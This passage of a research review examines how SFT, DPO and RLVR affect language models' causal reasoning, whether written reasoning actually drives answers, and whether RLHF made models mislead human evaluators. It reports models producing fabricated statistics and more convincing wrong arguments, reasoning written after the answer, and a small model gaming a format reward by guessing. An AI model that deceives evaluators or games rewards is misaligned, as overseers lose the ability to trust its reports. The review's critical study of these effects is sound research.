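Hüyük and colleagues had Phi-3 mini, a small model from Microsoft, answer each question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A language model reduced each answer to yes or no, and the rules of the problem determined which was right. Every correct answer could then serve as the preferred one in a pair with an incorrect answer to the same question.

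In a second version, called causal consistency feedback, the model answered the factual and counterfactual questions in one dialogue, and the two answers were ranked jointly by how many of the four statuses they got right. Together, the answers score 4 if both are correct, 3 if only the factual answer is correct, and 2 if the factual answer is wrong, regardless of the counterfactual answer.

Unlike human preferences, these preferences cannot favour a wrong conclusion for sounding careful, which matters for the suppression account. Under this rule, the cautious but wrong answer about the hospital's drug would lose every comparison with the correct one, however many labelers liked it. The experiment therefore tests whether DPO can turn accurate feedback into better causal answers, but not whether human feedback is accurate enough.

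Correctness labels have drawbacks too. Like RLVR's rewards, they ignore the reasoning, and a random guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Because they always mark the correct answer as preferred, the best-fitting reward gap between the two answers has no upper limit, whereas disagreement among labelers would keep it finite. The penalty for drifting from the starting model then no longer limits how far the model moves, and in practice only the length of the training run does.

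### Results on familiar and new relationships

Besides the puzzle, Hüyük and colleagues used three more realistic problems. One assigns treatments to breast cancer patients, another identifies faults on a power transmission line, and the third is a school mathematics question. Each is a single problem with changing details, so a test on the relationship used in training mostly presents a familiar problem with new numbers. They point out that a model could do well on such a test by recalling the training examples, so they also tested relationships it had not seen in training.

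The table gives the average error rate after training as a multiple of the rate before training. A value of 0.5 means the error rate halved, and a value above 1 means it rose. A → B stands for questions about how A affects B. In the three rows whose names mention induction or deduction, A affects B and B affects C.

| Test | Trained on | Tested on | SFT | DPO | DPO with consistency feedback | DPO, factual questions only |
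|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | A → B | A → B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Common effect | A → C | B → C | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Induction | A → B, B → C | A → C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Cause-based deduction | A → B, A → C | B → C | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Effect-based deduction | A → C, B → C | A → B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Common cause | A → B | A → C | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.04 | 1.75 |

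DPO on both kinds of question nearly halved the in-domain error. Consistency feedback lowered it a little more, though it beat plain DPO on only three of the five in-domain tests and did worse on the other two. SFT on the same questions did better than either method. A language model wrote the SFT answers, each beginning with the correct yes or no. So models can learn from correct causal feedback through DPO, but here they learned at least as well by imitating written answers.

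Most of the transfers also improved, but errors on the common-cause transfer rose by 62% under DPO and doubled when consistency feedback was added.

### What transferred

Hüyük and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the training examples covered. In their view, induction works well because training includes both the cause and the outcome in question, though never together. Common-cause training includes the cause but not the outcome. For deduction, they argue that if A also affects C directly, not only through B, a model trained only on interventions on A has little basis for judging how much of the effect passes through B.

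A simpler pattern also fits the table. In the three transfers with clear gains, the tested outcome had already been an outcome in training, so the factual question was familiar. That question was new in effect-based deduction and the common-cause transfer. Hüyük and colleagues similarly attribute some of the common-effect gains in the candy puzzle to better recall and not necessarily to better reasoning.

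We can check this because their detailed results list factual and counterfactual errors separately. The figures below are error rates on both kinds of question before and after DPO.

| Transfer | Problem | Factual errors | Counterfactual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common effect | Breast cancer | 23.6% → 3.0% | 28.9% → 22.4% |
| Common effect | Power line | 16.4% → 2.3% | 27.1% → 34.3% |
| Induction | Power line | 16.4% → 2.9% | 27.1% → 22.2% |
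| Induction | Mathematics | 47.4% → 16.1% | 26.3% → 26.9% |
| Cause-based deduction | Breast cancer | 23.6% → 4.3% | 28.9% → 24.4% |
| Cause-based deduction | Mathematics | 47.4% → 24.3% | 58.8% → 38.6% |
| Effect-based deduction | Mathematics | 50.3% → 39.5% | 51.1% → 61.7% |
| Common cause | Breast cancer | 23.6% → 53.9% | 28.9% → 63.6% |
| Common cause | Power line | 16.4% → 12.5% | 27.1% → 31.5% |

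Factual errors fell in eight of the nine tests, often steeply, but counterfactual errors fell in only four and rose in the other five. The only large fall in counterfactual errors, on the mathematics problem, probably owes little to counterfactual feedback, because DPO on factual questions alone cut the same error rate to 20.0%. The model therefore transferred mostly its ability to answer a factual question it had practised. The experiment offers little evidence that DPO taught it a general way to work out what an intervention would change.

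(The summary value of 0.95 for effect-based deduction appears to use the baseline of a different mathematics test. The average error rate was 50.7% before DPO and 50.6% after it, so nothing improved.)

The lack of practice with the new outcome can explain why the model failed to improve in the common-cause case, but not why its errors increased sharply. Nearly all of the increase comes from the breast cancer problem, where the error rate with consistency feedback was 2.9 times the original, compared with 1.15 times on the power line problem. The model got 80.2% of the factual questions about breast cancer wrong, while random guessing would get 50% wrong.

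The model may have learned which patients receive one treatment and repeated those answers when asked about another. If the two treatments mostly go to different patients, most of those answers would be wrong. Or the model may have given nearly every question the same reply, which was usually wrong. Either way, correct feedback on one causal question made the answers to a closely related one much worse, and DPO worsened them more than SFT did.

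### Counterfactuals with a hidden variable

In *Executable Counterfactuals*, Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests described as counterfactual contain only intervention questions. If a question states every relevant fact, a model can change one value and calculate forward without inferring anything from what actually happened. The researchers criticize CounterBench, among others, on these grounds. By the same standard, the candy puzzle also asks only about an intervention, since it states how much candy each guest received.

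Vashishtha and colleagues hide a variable so that solving the problem requires the missing step. In one of their word problems, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unstated service fee per tray, and the order costs $353.88. The task is to find what eleven trays would have cost. The discounted price of six trays is $350.88, so the fees come to $3.00, or $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays would therefore have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, which is $648.78. The intervention version is identical except that it states the fee.

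Most of their questions use short computer programs instead. The model sees the program's code, one input and the resulting output, but not the value of a hidden variable r. It has to say what the output would have been for a different input with the same r. Sometimes several values of r fit the observed output, and then the correct answer is the full list of possible results. This handles uncertainty more carefully than a yes-or-no question can. The case of the severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered also has a range of possible answers.

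Hiding the variable made the questions much harder. Vashishtha and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 25–40% from the intervention version to the counterfactual version for leading models of the time, such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. On the word problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 68.6%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 95.1% to 82.2%. They trace many failures to working back to the hidden value. Part of the drop could reflect the extra calculation, because the counterfactual version requires all the steps of the intervention version and more.

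### Imitation and RLVR on the same programs

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, a family of open chat models, on programs built from if-else conditions. For SFT, the models imitated worked solutions from a larger reasoning model. For RLVR, the models wrote their own solutions and received a reward when the final list of answers was exactly right. The tests included longer if-else programs, programs with three hidden variables, and programs with while-loops, which repeat a step as long as a condition holds.

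Each cell below gives the percentage of questions with an exactly correct answer, first before training, then after SFT and after RLVR.

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-else, as in training | 5.3 / 44.4 / 20.2 | 11.8 / 53.2 / 55.2 | 13.9 / 59.0 / 67.8 |
| Longer if-else | 12.8 / 32.0 / 39.6 | 16.7 / 34.7 / 39.3 | 28.2 / 41.7 / 58.3 |
| Three hidden variables | 7.4 / 20.7 / 25.2 | 11.1 / 21.6 / 35.9 | 17.9 / 23.3 / 36.3 |
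| While-loops | 0.8 / 2.4 / 4.2 | 2.7 / 2.2 / 10.5 | 3.3 / 2.1 / 8.1 |

SFT generalised better, and RLVR less well, than Vashishtha and colleagues suggest when they summarise the results as a failure for SFT and a success for RLVR. At all three model sizes, SFT beat the starting model on tests with longer programs and on tests with several hidden variables. It fell below the starting model only on while-loops, and only for the two larger models. RLVR did better than SFT in every test outside the training distribution, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still got more than 90% of while-loop questions wrong.

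The word problems test transfer more strictly because the training contained only code. RLVR improved accuracy on them at every size, while SFT consistently failed to transfer. A model that had learned only patterns in the training programs would have had little to apply to Ravi's catering bill, so the RLVR result is better evidence that a model learned a general procedure than anything in the DPO experiment.

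Some of the gain on familiar programs may have come from learning to list all the possible answers. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored much higher when partial lists earned credit (38.8) than when they did not (13.9), which suggests that it often found part of the answer. Listing answers more completely can't explain the whole improvement, because with three hidden variables the partial-credit score also nearly doubled, from 21.6 to 40.3.

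The SFT and RLVR models also differed in whose solutions they learned from, not only in the source of feedback. The SFT models copied another model's long solutions, which may have been hard for small models to reproduce, while the RLVR models trained on their own. SFT on correct solutions sampled from the model itself would have been a closer comparison.

To see what had changed, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the written solutions on planning and execution. A good plan first uses the observed output to find the hidden value and then calculates forward. After RLVR, the models had the highest planning scores on every set of programs, but they often miscalculated on programs with while-loops or several hidden variables. After SFT, planning scores dropped on unfamiliar programs, and the models sometimes assumed a value for r without deriving it.

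The grading instructions give low marks for trying every possible hidden value, even though this can be a valid method. If r is a whole number between 2 and 8, for example, testing all seven values against the observed output is a valid way to find it. The planning score therefore partly measures whether a solution follows the expected style. The next section discusses the separate problem of whether the written steps determine the answer at all.

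### Learning to calculate on causal graphs

Lu and colleagues used RLVR on a more mathematical task. Each fully specified question covers ten yes-or-no variables and asks for the distribution of one of them. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on one type of question (association, intervention or counterfactual) and tested each model on all three. Their main analysis excludes questions where the observation or intervention makes no measurable difference, since a model could answer those correctly while ignoring it.

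When training and testing used the same kind of question, RLVR beat SFT on association and intervention questions for the two larger models. It did worse than SFT for the 3-billion-parameter model, and on counterfactual questions it had no advantage at any size. When training and testing used different kinds of question, RLVR again beat SFT for the two larger models, so training on one level of Pearl's ladder helped with the others.

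This transfer is not very surprising, because the questions supply the complete causal model and every level requires the same skills, combining probabilities and doing arithmetic. A model that gets better at long sums will improve on all three levels even if it learns nothing about how they differ.

The main SFT comparison is also seriously confounded, because the SFT models gave the distribution straight away while the RLVR models reasoned in writing first. Written reasoning alone made a large difference. On association and intervention questions, the largest model did better when asked to reason, with no further training, than it did after SFT. Some of RLVR's advantage must therefore come from the reasoning format. SFT tended to do better on simple questions and RLVR on complex ones, and the SFT models were often only approximately right. This is what one would expect if the SFT models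 had learned to estimate answers and the RLVR models to calculate them.

### Why the smallest model stopped reasoning

The central step in this task is marginalisation, which means summing over the possible values of variables the question doesn't ask about. Averaging the recovery rates of severe and mild patients in the hospital example was one such step. With eight such variables, a single formula covering every combination has 256 terms. A safer method removes one or two variables at a time and carries the result forward.

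Before training, all three models tried to write out the marginalisation. After RLVR, the two larger models kept doing so and shifted towards the step-by-step method, especially on complex questions. The 3-billion-parameter model mostly stopped and stated an answer without any calculation.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the smallest model stopped calculating because its written calculations were so rarely correct. This is plausible given how RLVR works. For each question, the model wrote 32 attempts, and training strengthened those that received more than the group's average reward. If a model solves a question in 1% of its attempts, all 32 will fail about 72% of the time, leaving no correct calculation to strengthen. But a wrong answer in the right format still receives a reward of 0.2. A long calculation that goes wrong may not end in a usable distribution, whereas a short guess almost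 always does, so guessing receives a higher average reward when correct calculations are rare enough.

Evidence suggests that the larger models' reasoning itself improved. Lu and colleagues used o4-mini to check 80 solutions per level for errors of principle, such as treating an intervention as an observation or assuming that two related variables are independent. These errors became much less common after RLVR, and solutions that contained them usually had wrong answers. o4-mini's judgments matched those of one of the researchers in only 25 of 30 checks for errors, but the reported reduction is large.

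A standard way to answer counterfactual questions is to draw two copies of the causal graph, one for what happened and one for the altered situation, that share the same background conditions. Lu and colleagues found no attempt at this in the solutions they reviewed, before or after training, and explaining the method in the prompt hardly changed the accuracy. RLVR thus refined a method that the larger models already used but did not lead them to try this one, which is what the elicitation view predicts.

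### Reward, method and starting ability

All three experiments rewarded correct conclusions, so they don't show what happens when training rewards human approval instead. But DPO with accurate labels reduced errors on the questions it covered, which makes it harder to attribute failures of ordinary preference training to DPO itself. If training on human preferences doesn't reduce these errors, the more likely causes are what evaluators notice and like, or the small number of causal questions in ordinary preference data.

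The effect of the training method is harder to isolate. In the DPO experiment, SFT did better than DPO on familiar questions and did less harm on the common-cause transfer. In the two RLVR studies, RLVR usually generalised better than SFT, but the SFT models had either copied another model's solutions or answered without written reasoning. No study compared DPO with RLVR on the same model and questions. RLVR may have an advantage because it scores new solutions as the model changes. But the DPO experiment trained on one narrow problem at a time, while the RLVR studies used many different programs or graphs, and that variety alone could explain the better transfer.

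The evidence that starting ability matters is stronger, because the two RLVR studies used the same model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They also used variants of the same algorithm and rewarded correct final answers. On the programs, the model was exactly right 11.8% of the time before training and 55.2% after, and the improvement carried over to word problems. On the graphs, where its written calculations rarely succeeded before training, it stopped calculating. A reward for correct answers can strengthen sound reasoning only if the model already produces some. This applies at least as much to human preferences, because labelers who compare several flawed answers can only choose the one they find least objectionable.

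## Whether the written reasoning determines the answer: one model before and after DPO

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, studied whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer. Their results bear on how far that reasoning can be trusted, but they don't show how well a model answers causal questions, because the tasks are arithmetic and logic problems. A model may arrive at an answer first and then write plausible steps to fit it. Training could then improve the steps without changing how the model reaches its answers, and evaluators who read the steps would overestimate how well it reasons.

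### Two interventions

Fu and colleagues use two interventions to test whether the model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The first replaces the reasoning with a randomised version. The second leaves the reasoning unchanged and adds a misleading hint to the prompt, "I think the answer is w", where w is wrong. If the answer comes from the reasoning, the first intervention should lower accuracy and the second should not.

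The method comes from *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. In that paper, "random" reasoning is the model's own text with errors added. For mathematics problems, they replaced the numbers in the text with random digits, and for logic problems, they made the last third of the statements negative. They altered the end because changes to the beginning or middle of a logical argument had little effect.

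Fu and colleagues measure the effect as a share of the largest possible fall in accuracy. In practice, with A for accuracy, this is

$$\text{relative effect} = \frac{\max(0,\; A_{before} - A_{after})}{A_{before}}$$

They then test whether each effect is significant at p < 0.01 using McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. Together, the two results determine which of four causal structures a model is assigned for each task.

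| | Hint has no significant effect | Hint has a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Altered reasoning has a significant effect** | Causal chain (the ideal) | Full connection |
| **Altered reasoning has no significant effect** | Isolation | Common cause |

Fu and colleagues interpret the written reasoning in a common-cause structure as an explanation of an answer the model already had, and they interpret isolation as memorisation.

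DeepSeek-R1's results on three-digit multiplication illustrate the classification. The model writes a long "thinking" text, then a shorter set of steps with the answer. It normally got 99.0% of the problems right, but with altered steps it got 65.2%, a relative effect of (0.990 − 0.652)/0.990 = 34.1%. With the misleading hint it got 98.2%, an effect of 0.8%, and with altered thinking 98.8%, an effect of 0.2%. Only the effect of altering the steps was significant, so the structure is classified as a causal chain.

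Even in this ideal case, about two thirds of the answers were still right after the steps were altered. The model could have copied the result from its thinking text, which that intervention left intact, or corrected the wrong digits. A small effect can therefore mean either that a model doesn't use its written reasoning or that it corrects errors in it, and these have opposite implications for how well it reasons.

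### Mistral-7B after each training stage

Fu and colleagues compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained with SFT, and one trained with SFT followed by DPO. All three received four worked examples in the prompt, because the base model does not reliably follow instructions without them. The effects and accuracies below are averages over six tasks.

| | Base | SFT | DPO |
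|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of altered reasoning | 39.9% | 32.4% | 30.1% |
| Effect of misleading hint | 36.9% | 39.4% | 19.7% |
| Accuracy | 0.313 | 0.300 | 0.275 |
| Tasks with the ideal structure | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

(The paper's text gives 0.138 for the DPO model's reasoning effect, which its table gives as 30.1%. The 0.138 appears in Bao and colleagues' paper, which averaged absolute changes in accuracy.)

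Taken at face value, the results show that DPO halved the influence of a misleading hint but did not raise accuracy or make the answers depend more on the reasoning. Fu and colleagues call this a trade-off because preference training suppresses spurious influences but may also weaken genuine ones. The pattern resembles the suppression of visible errors, since evaluators can easily notice when a model repeats a user's wrong suggestion.

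Some of these percentages represent few correct answers, which the averages don't show. Bao and colleagues published the underlying accuracies, and the next table combines them with Fu and colleagues' effects. Each cell gives percentages for the base, SFT and DPO models, in that order. Accuracy is the percentage of questions the models answered correctly when given their own unaltered reasoning and asked only for the answer.

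| Task | Accuracy | Effect of altered reasoning | Effect of hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.2 / 3.0 / 0.0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 0 |
| Multiplication | 17.6 / 5.2 / 1.0 | 100 / 92.3 / 60.0 | 6.8 / 57.7 / 60.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.4 / 48.4 / 32.4 | 98.2 / 97.1 / 96.3 | 2.3 / 9.5 / 8.6 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 51.0 / 37.7 / 31.0 | 32.0 / 0 / 0 | 87.8 / 12.0 / 11.3 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 42.2 / 24.0 / 39.7 | 0 / 0 / 12.3 | 24.4 / 34.6 / 8.6 |
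| LogiQA (logic) | 44.3 / 46.0 / 48.5 | 9.0 / 5.0 / 12.0 | 0 / 22.8 / 29.9 |

On addition, the base model got one problem in 500 right and lost it when the hint appeared, an effect of 100%. The DPO model got none right, so it had nothing to lose and its effect counts as zero. Without addition, the average effect of the hint is 24.3% for the base model, 27.3% after SFT and 23.7% after DPO, and most of the apparent improvement disappears. (One entry also looks wrong. Bao and colleagues' accuracies imply a hint effect of 23.3% for the SFT model on ProofWriter, not 12.0%, which would raise the SFT average without addition to 29.6%.)

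The small drop in the reasoning effect between SFT and DPO is no more reliable. It comes from multiplication, where the DPO model had five correct answers and lost three of them. That 60% effect was not significant, but a 1.8% effect for DeepSeek-R1 on addition was, so DeepSeek-R1 did not get the ideal label on that task. The labels therefore depend heavily on how many answers a model initially gets right. The DPO model's structure on addition is labelled "isolation", but the model got every addition problem wrong, so it can hardly have memorised the answers.

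Guessing causes a similar problem in the logic tasks. ProofWriter and FOLIO offer three options, so a model that guesses gets about a third right whether or not its reasoning has been altered. The DPO model did no better than that on ProofWriter, at 31.0%. On FOLIO, the SFT model got 49.0% right when it wrote its reasoning and answer together, but only 24.0% when it received the same reasoning back and had to answer. The procedure itself must have disturbed its answers, so the later fall in the hint effect, from 34.6% to 8.6%, is hard to trust.

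All three models scored clearly above chance only on GSM8K and LogiQA. On both, the hint influenced the model more after SFT and DPO than it influenced the base model. Altering the reasoning had about the same effect at every stage, close to total on GSM8K and small on LogiQA.

Even the number of tasks with the ideal structure depends on the procedure. Fu and colleagues report the ideal structure in 3, 0 and 1 of the six tasks. Bao and colleagues, who also paraphrased the instructions and supplied correct reasoning, found it in 1, 0 and 1.

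### When the model receives correct reasoning

In another intervention, Bao and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with a correct solution and asked for the answer. This gives clearer evidence because it produces many more correct answers.

| | Base | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct reasoning | 100% | 99.4% | 84.6% |
| GSM8K, correct reasoning and misleading hint | 98.8% | 90.4% | 73.4% |
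| ProofWriter, correct reasoning | 85.5% | 75.5% | 54.8% |
| ProofWriter, correct reasoning and misleading hint | 13.8% | 9.0% | 34.8% |

When given a correct solution to a school mathematics problem, the SFT model almost always gave the right answer, while the DPO model failed in 15% of cases. Some of these failures may be badly formatted answers, but the same decline appears on ProofWriter. These results are better evidence than the averages that DPO made this model's answers depend less on the written reasoning. CaLM found something similar for Llama 2, whose chat version used worked calculations less than its base model did.

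The ProofWriter results also provide the best evidence that DPO made the model more resistant to hints. The hint cut the SFT model's accuracy from 75.5% to 9.0%, but the DPO model's only from 54.8% to 34.8%. The DPO model's lower starting accuracy can't explain the difference, because it was more accurate than the SFT model when both were given the hint. On GSM8K, however, DPO did not make the model more resistant.

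There is no sign that preference training made this model's reasoning more effective, and the evidence that it reduced the influence of a wrong suggestion is mixed. These results come from one small model from 2023, and the worked examples in the prompt may have suited the base model best. A stronger model that solves most of the problems would give a fairer test, because every effect would be measured on hundreds of correct answers.

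### RLVR and the same measures

Fu and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics word problems and report that the number of tasks with an ideal structure rose from 1 to 4 out of 6, while accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.62. They conclude that RLVR reduces spurious influences and strengthens genuine ones.

Their figures support only the first half of that claim. The average effect of the hint fell from 7.5% to 5.5%, but the average effect of altered reasoning also fell, from 61.2% to 58.7%. All three new ideal structures appeared because the hint's effect was no longer significant. On LogiQA, it lost significance after falling only from 3.1% to 1.9%. On MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, the hint's effect fell from 13.1% to zero, and the effect of altered reasoning fell from 90.2% to 72.9%. On addition, the hint's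 effect rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

A separate test does suggest the model became harder to distract. Fu and colleagues added one or two irrelevant numerical facts to each MATH500 problem. Before RLVR, these additions reduced accuracy by 39% relative to the original problems. After 2,000 training steps, they reduced it by about 17%.

When Fu and colleagues instead applied RLVR to the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, both measures improved. Averaged over the six tasks, the effect of altered reasoning rose from 41% to 65%, and the effect of the hint fell from 56% to 15%. But the instruction-tuned version had already reached 61% and 7.5% before any RLVR. Instruction tuning thus seems to have strengthened the link between reasoning and answer in Qwen, whereas SFT seems to have weakened it in Mistral. The effects of these training stages evidently depend heavily on the data and the model.

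### Cutting the reasoning short

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested RLVR in a way that avoids adding errors for the model to correct. They cut the reasoning off after each token, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability of the answer it had given after its full reasoning. With $p_k$ for that probability after k tokens and T for the full length, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

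$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} JS(p_k,\, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, here the chances of giving that answer or not. A score near zero means that the model was about as likely to give its answer at the start as at the end. The score also falls if a model finishes its calculation early and keeps writing, so a low value is not proof that the reasoning was useless.

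Yu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, the same model Fu and colleagues used, on 40 tasks such as geometry, matrix operations and small logic puzzles. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. CIR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

To check whether the reasoning was needed, they trained separate models to answer without any. On tasks where the reasoning had become both unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, these models did about 5 points better on average than those trained to reason. Where the reasoning scored well on either measure, the models that reasoned did 18 points better. This makes it much less likely that the reasoning scored low merely because the models kept writing after they had worked out the answer.

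For eight tasks with scores near zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 by the end of RLVR, compared with about 0.05 without them. Adding CIR to the reward also raised it without reducing accuracy. So rewarding correct answers alone doesn't make a model depend on its reasoning, but training can encourage this directly.

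### Other kinds of faithfulness

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether a second model could tell from the written reasoning that a hint had influenced the answer. Detection usually became easier early in RLVR and then levelled off. Training data that included instruction-following problems helped most, while training Qwen3-4B on science problems made its reasoning on code less informative. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to a stronger effect of the reasoning on the answer. Written reasoning can therefore reveal a hint more often without having more influence on the answer.

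Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer (another language model) predict the first model's answers to similar questions. The explanations helped for all 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and eliminated 11% to 37% of the observers' errors. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. An explanation can pass this test even if the model wrote it after settling on the answer, as long as it names the factors that mattered.

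*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines whether models silently depart from their assigned task as they go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. In a controlled training run, SFT widened the gap in task faithfulness by 8.7 percentage points, and DPO widened it by a further 11.5. RLVR did not close the gap in any of the model families tested. The SFT and DPO stages used different data as well as different methods, so the larger increase under DPO may come from what the preferences rewarded rather than from the DPO algorithm.

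## Experiments outside causal reasoning in which preference training hid errors

If preference training suppresses visible errors, people should find wrong answers harder to spot afterward. The best evidence that this can happen comes from tasks other than causal reasoning. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers a model gave before and after RLHF, on reading comprehension and programming problems with known solutions.

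### Wrong answers that people accept

Each reading question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had one correct answer and one tempting wrong answer. The model had to choose an answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. They trained the task-specific reward on people's judgements of arguments about reading questions, and the general reward on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. In a pilot, evaluators wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset and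 0 otherwise.

Afterwards, 35 experienced readers judged the answers to the reading questions, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run it on their own tests. Nobody in either group knew which version of the model had produced the work they were judging.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
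|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators started out only slightly more accurate than chance and ended up less accurate than chance.

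These figures also show whether the evaluators simply became more lenient. If true accuracy stayed the same, approval changed by the increase in wrong answers accepted minus the increase in right answers rejected, and the error rate changed by the sum of the two. For programming, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra mistakes were wrong programs that evaluators accepted. With the task-specific reading reward, wrong acceptances rose by about 11 points and wrong rejections by about 5. Leniency would have made wrong rejections rarer, so these evaluators had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

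When Wen and colleagues repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, accuracy rose and the acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. Since the reinforcement learning was the same, this suggests that the problem came from imitating human judgement.

The evaluators' comments suggest that after RLHF the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented quotations more convincing, and that its programs contained fewer of the errors people look for first. Before RLHF, the arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. In one pair of programs, the one written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the dataset's tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%, but only the earlier one failed the evaluators' own tests.

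One of the published reading examples involves a causal claim. The question was what redirecting funds in relation to open-access journals could do, and the model wrongly answered, both before and after RLHF, that it would increase publishers' funds. After RLHF, the model justified this answer with figures for the gain to the British and American economies, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. An evaluator agreed with the answer because of the statistics. Even real figures of this kind would not have supported the claim, because they don't measure publishers' income.

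Wen and colleagues also report that evaluators missed a "causal fallacy", but the error concerned a definition rather than cause and effect. The faulty step was about whether hybrid journals practise green open access.

### A rerun with the full story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reading experiment had withheld most of the story from the model by cutting each passage to about 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened ones. The reward models received none of the story. Training could therefore reward an argument for being persuasive but almost never for being correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter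 about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the general reward model, switched to a newer model that could handle long texts, and had it reason in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they went back to the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story.

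The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments, and that the original paper never mentions this restriction on its own judges. They don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Their rerun covers one of the three cases and involved no human evaluators, so the remaining wrong answers may still have become more convincing, although there were far fewer of them. Even if people's acceptance of wrong answers had risen as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, answers that were both wrong and accepted would have fallen from 24% of the total to 20%. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the training program had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited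 solutions to 384 tokens, but they did not rerun that experiment.

Both versions of the reading experiment have counterparts among causal questions. If a prompt gives only the hospital's overall recovery rates, neither the evaluator nor the model can work out whether the drug helps. The evaluator can then compare only the style of the answers, as with the shortened stories. If the prompt includes the rates for severe and mild cases and rules out other confounders, a careful evaluator can check the calculation, so RLHF can reward correct answers. The reading task forced a choice, however, while the correct reply to the first prompt is that the figures don't show whether the drug helps.

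### Swapped preferences and a rising reward

Even evaluators who have the information may not use it. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI replies and explained some of their choices. On four of each person's 20 trials, the page asking for the explanation presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but praised the other reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate when it was shown instead.

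This result shows that people can give sensible-sounding reasons for preferring an answer they had just rejected, so their written reasons are poor evidence that they checked the content. It does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, because ordinary preference collection doesn't involve swapping replies like this. Language models used as judges can have a similar weakness. DeepSeek-R1 accepted a false report of its own choice in 51.7% of cases when it had answered with only a letter, and in 1.5% when its earlier explanation was still in view.

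In another experiment, Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's public preference dataset with 0% to 50% of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster. The small model's gap halved when 16% of the labels were reversed, and a larger model's gap halved at 33%.

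To test how this affects a model's answers, Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and selected the reply that each reward model scored highest from a growing number of them. A reward model trained on uncorrupted labels then scored the selected replies. With half the labels reversed, the selected replies were no better than randomly chosen ones, but the corrupted model's own scores for them kept rising as the number of available replies grew.

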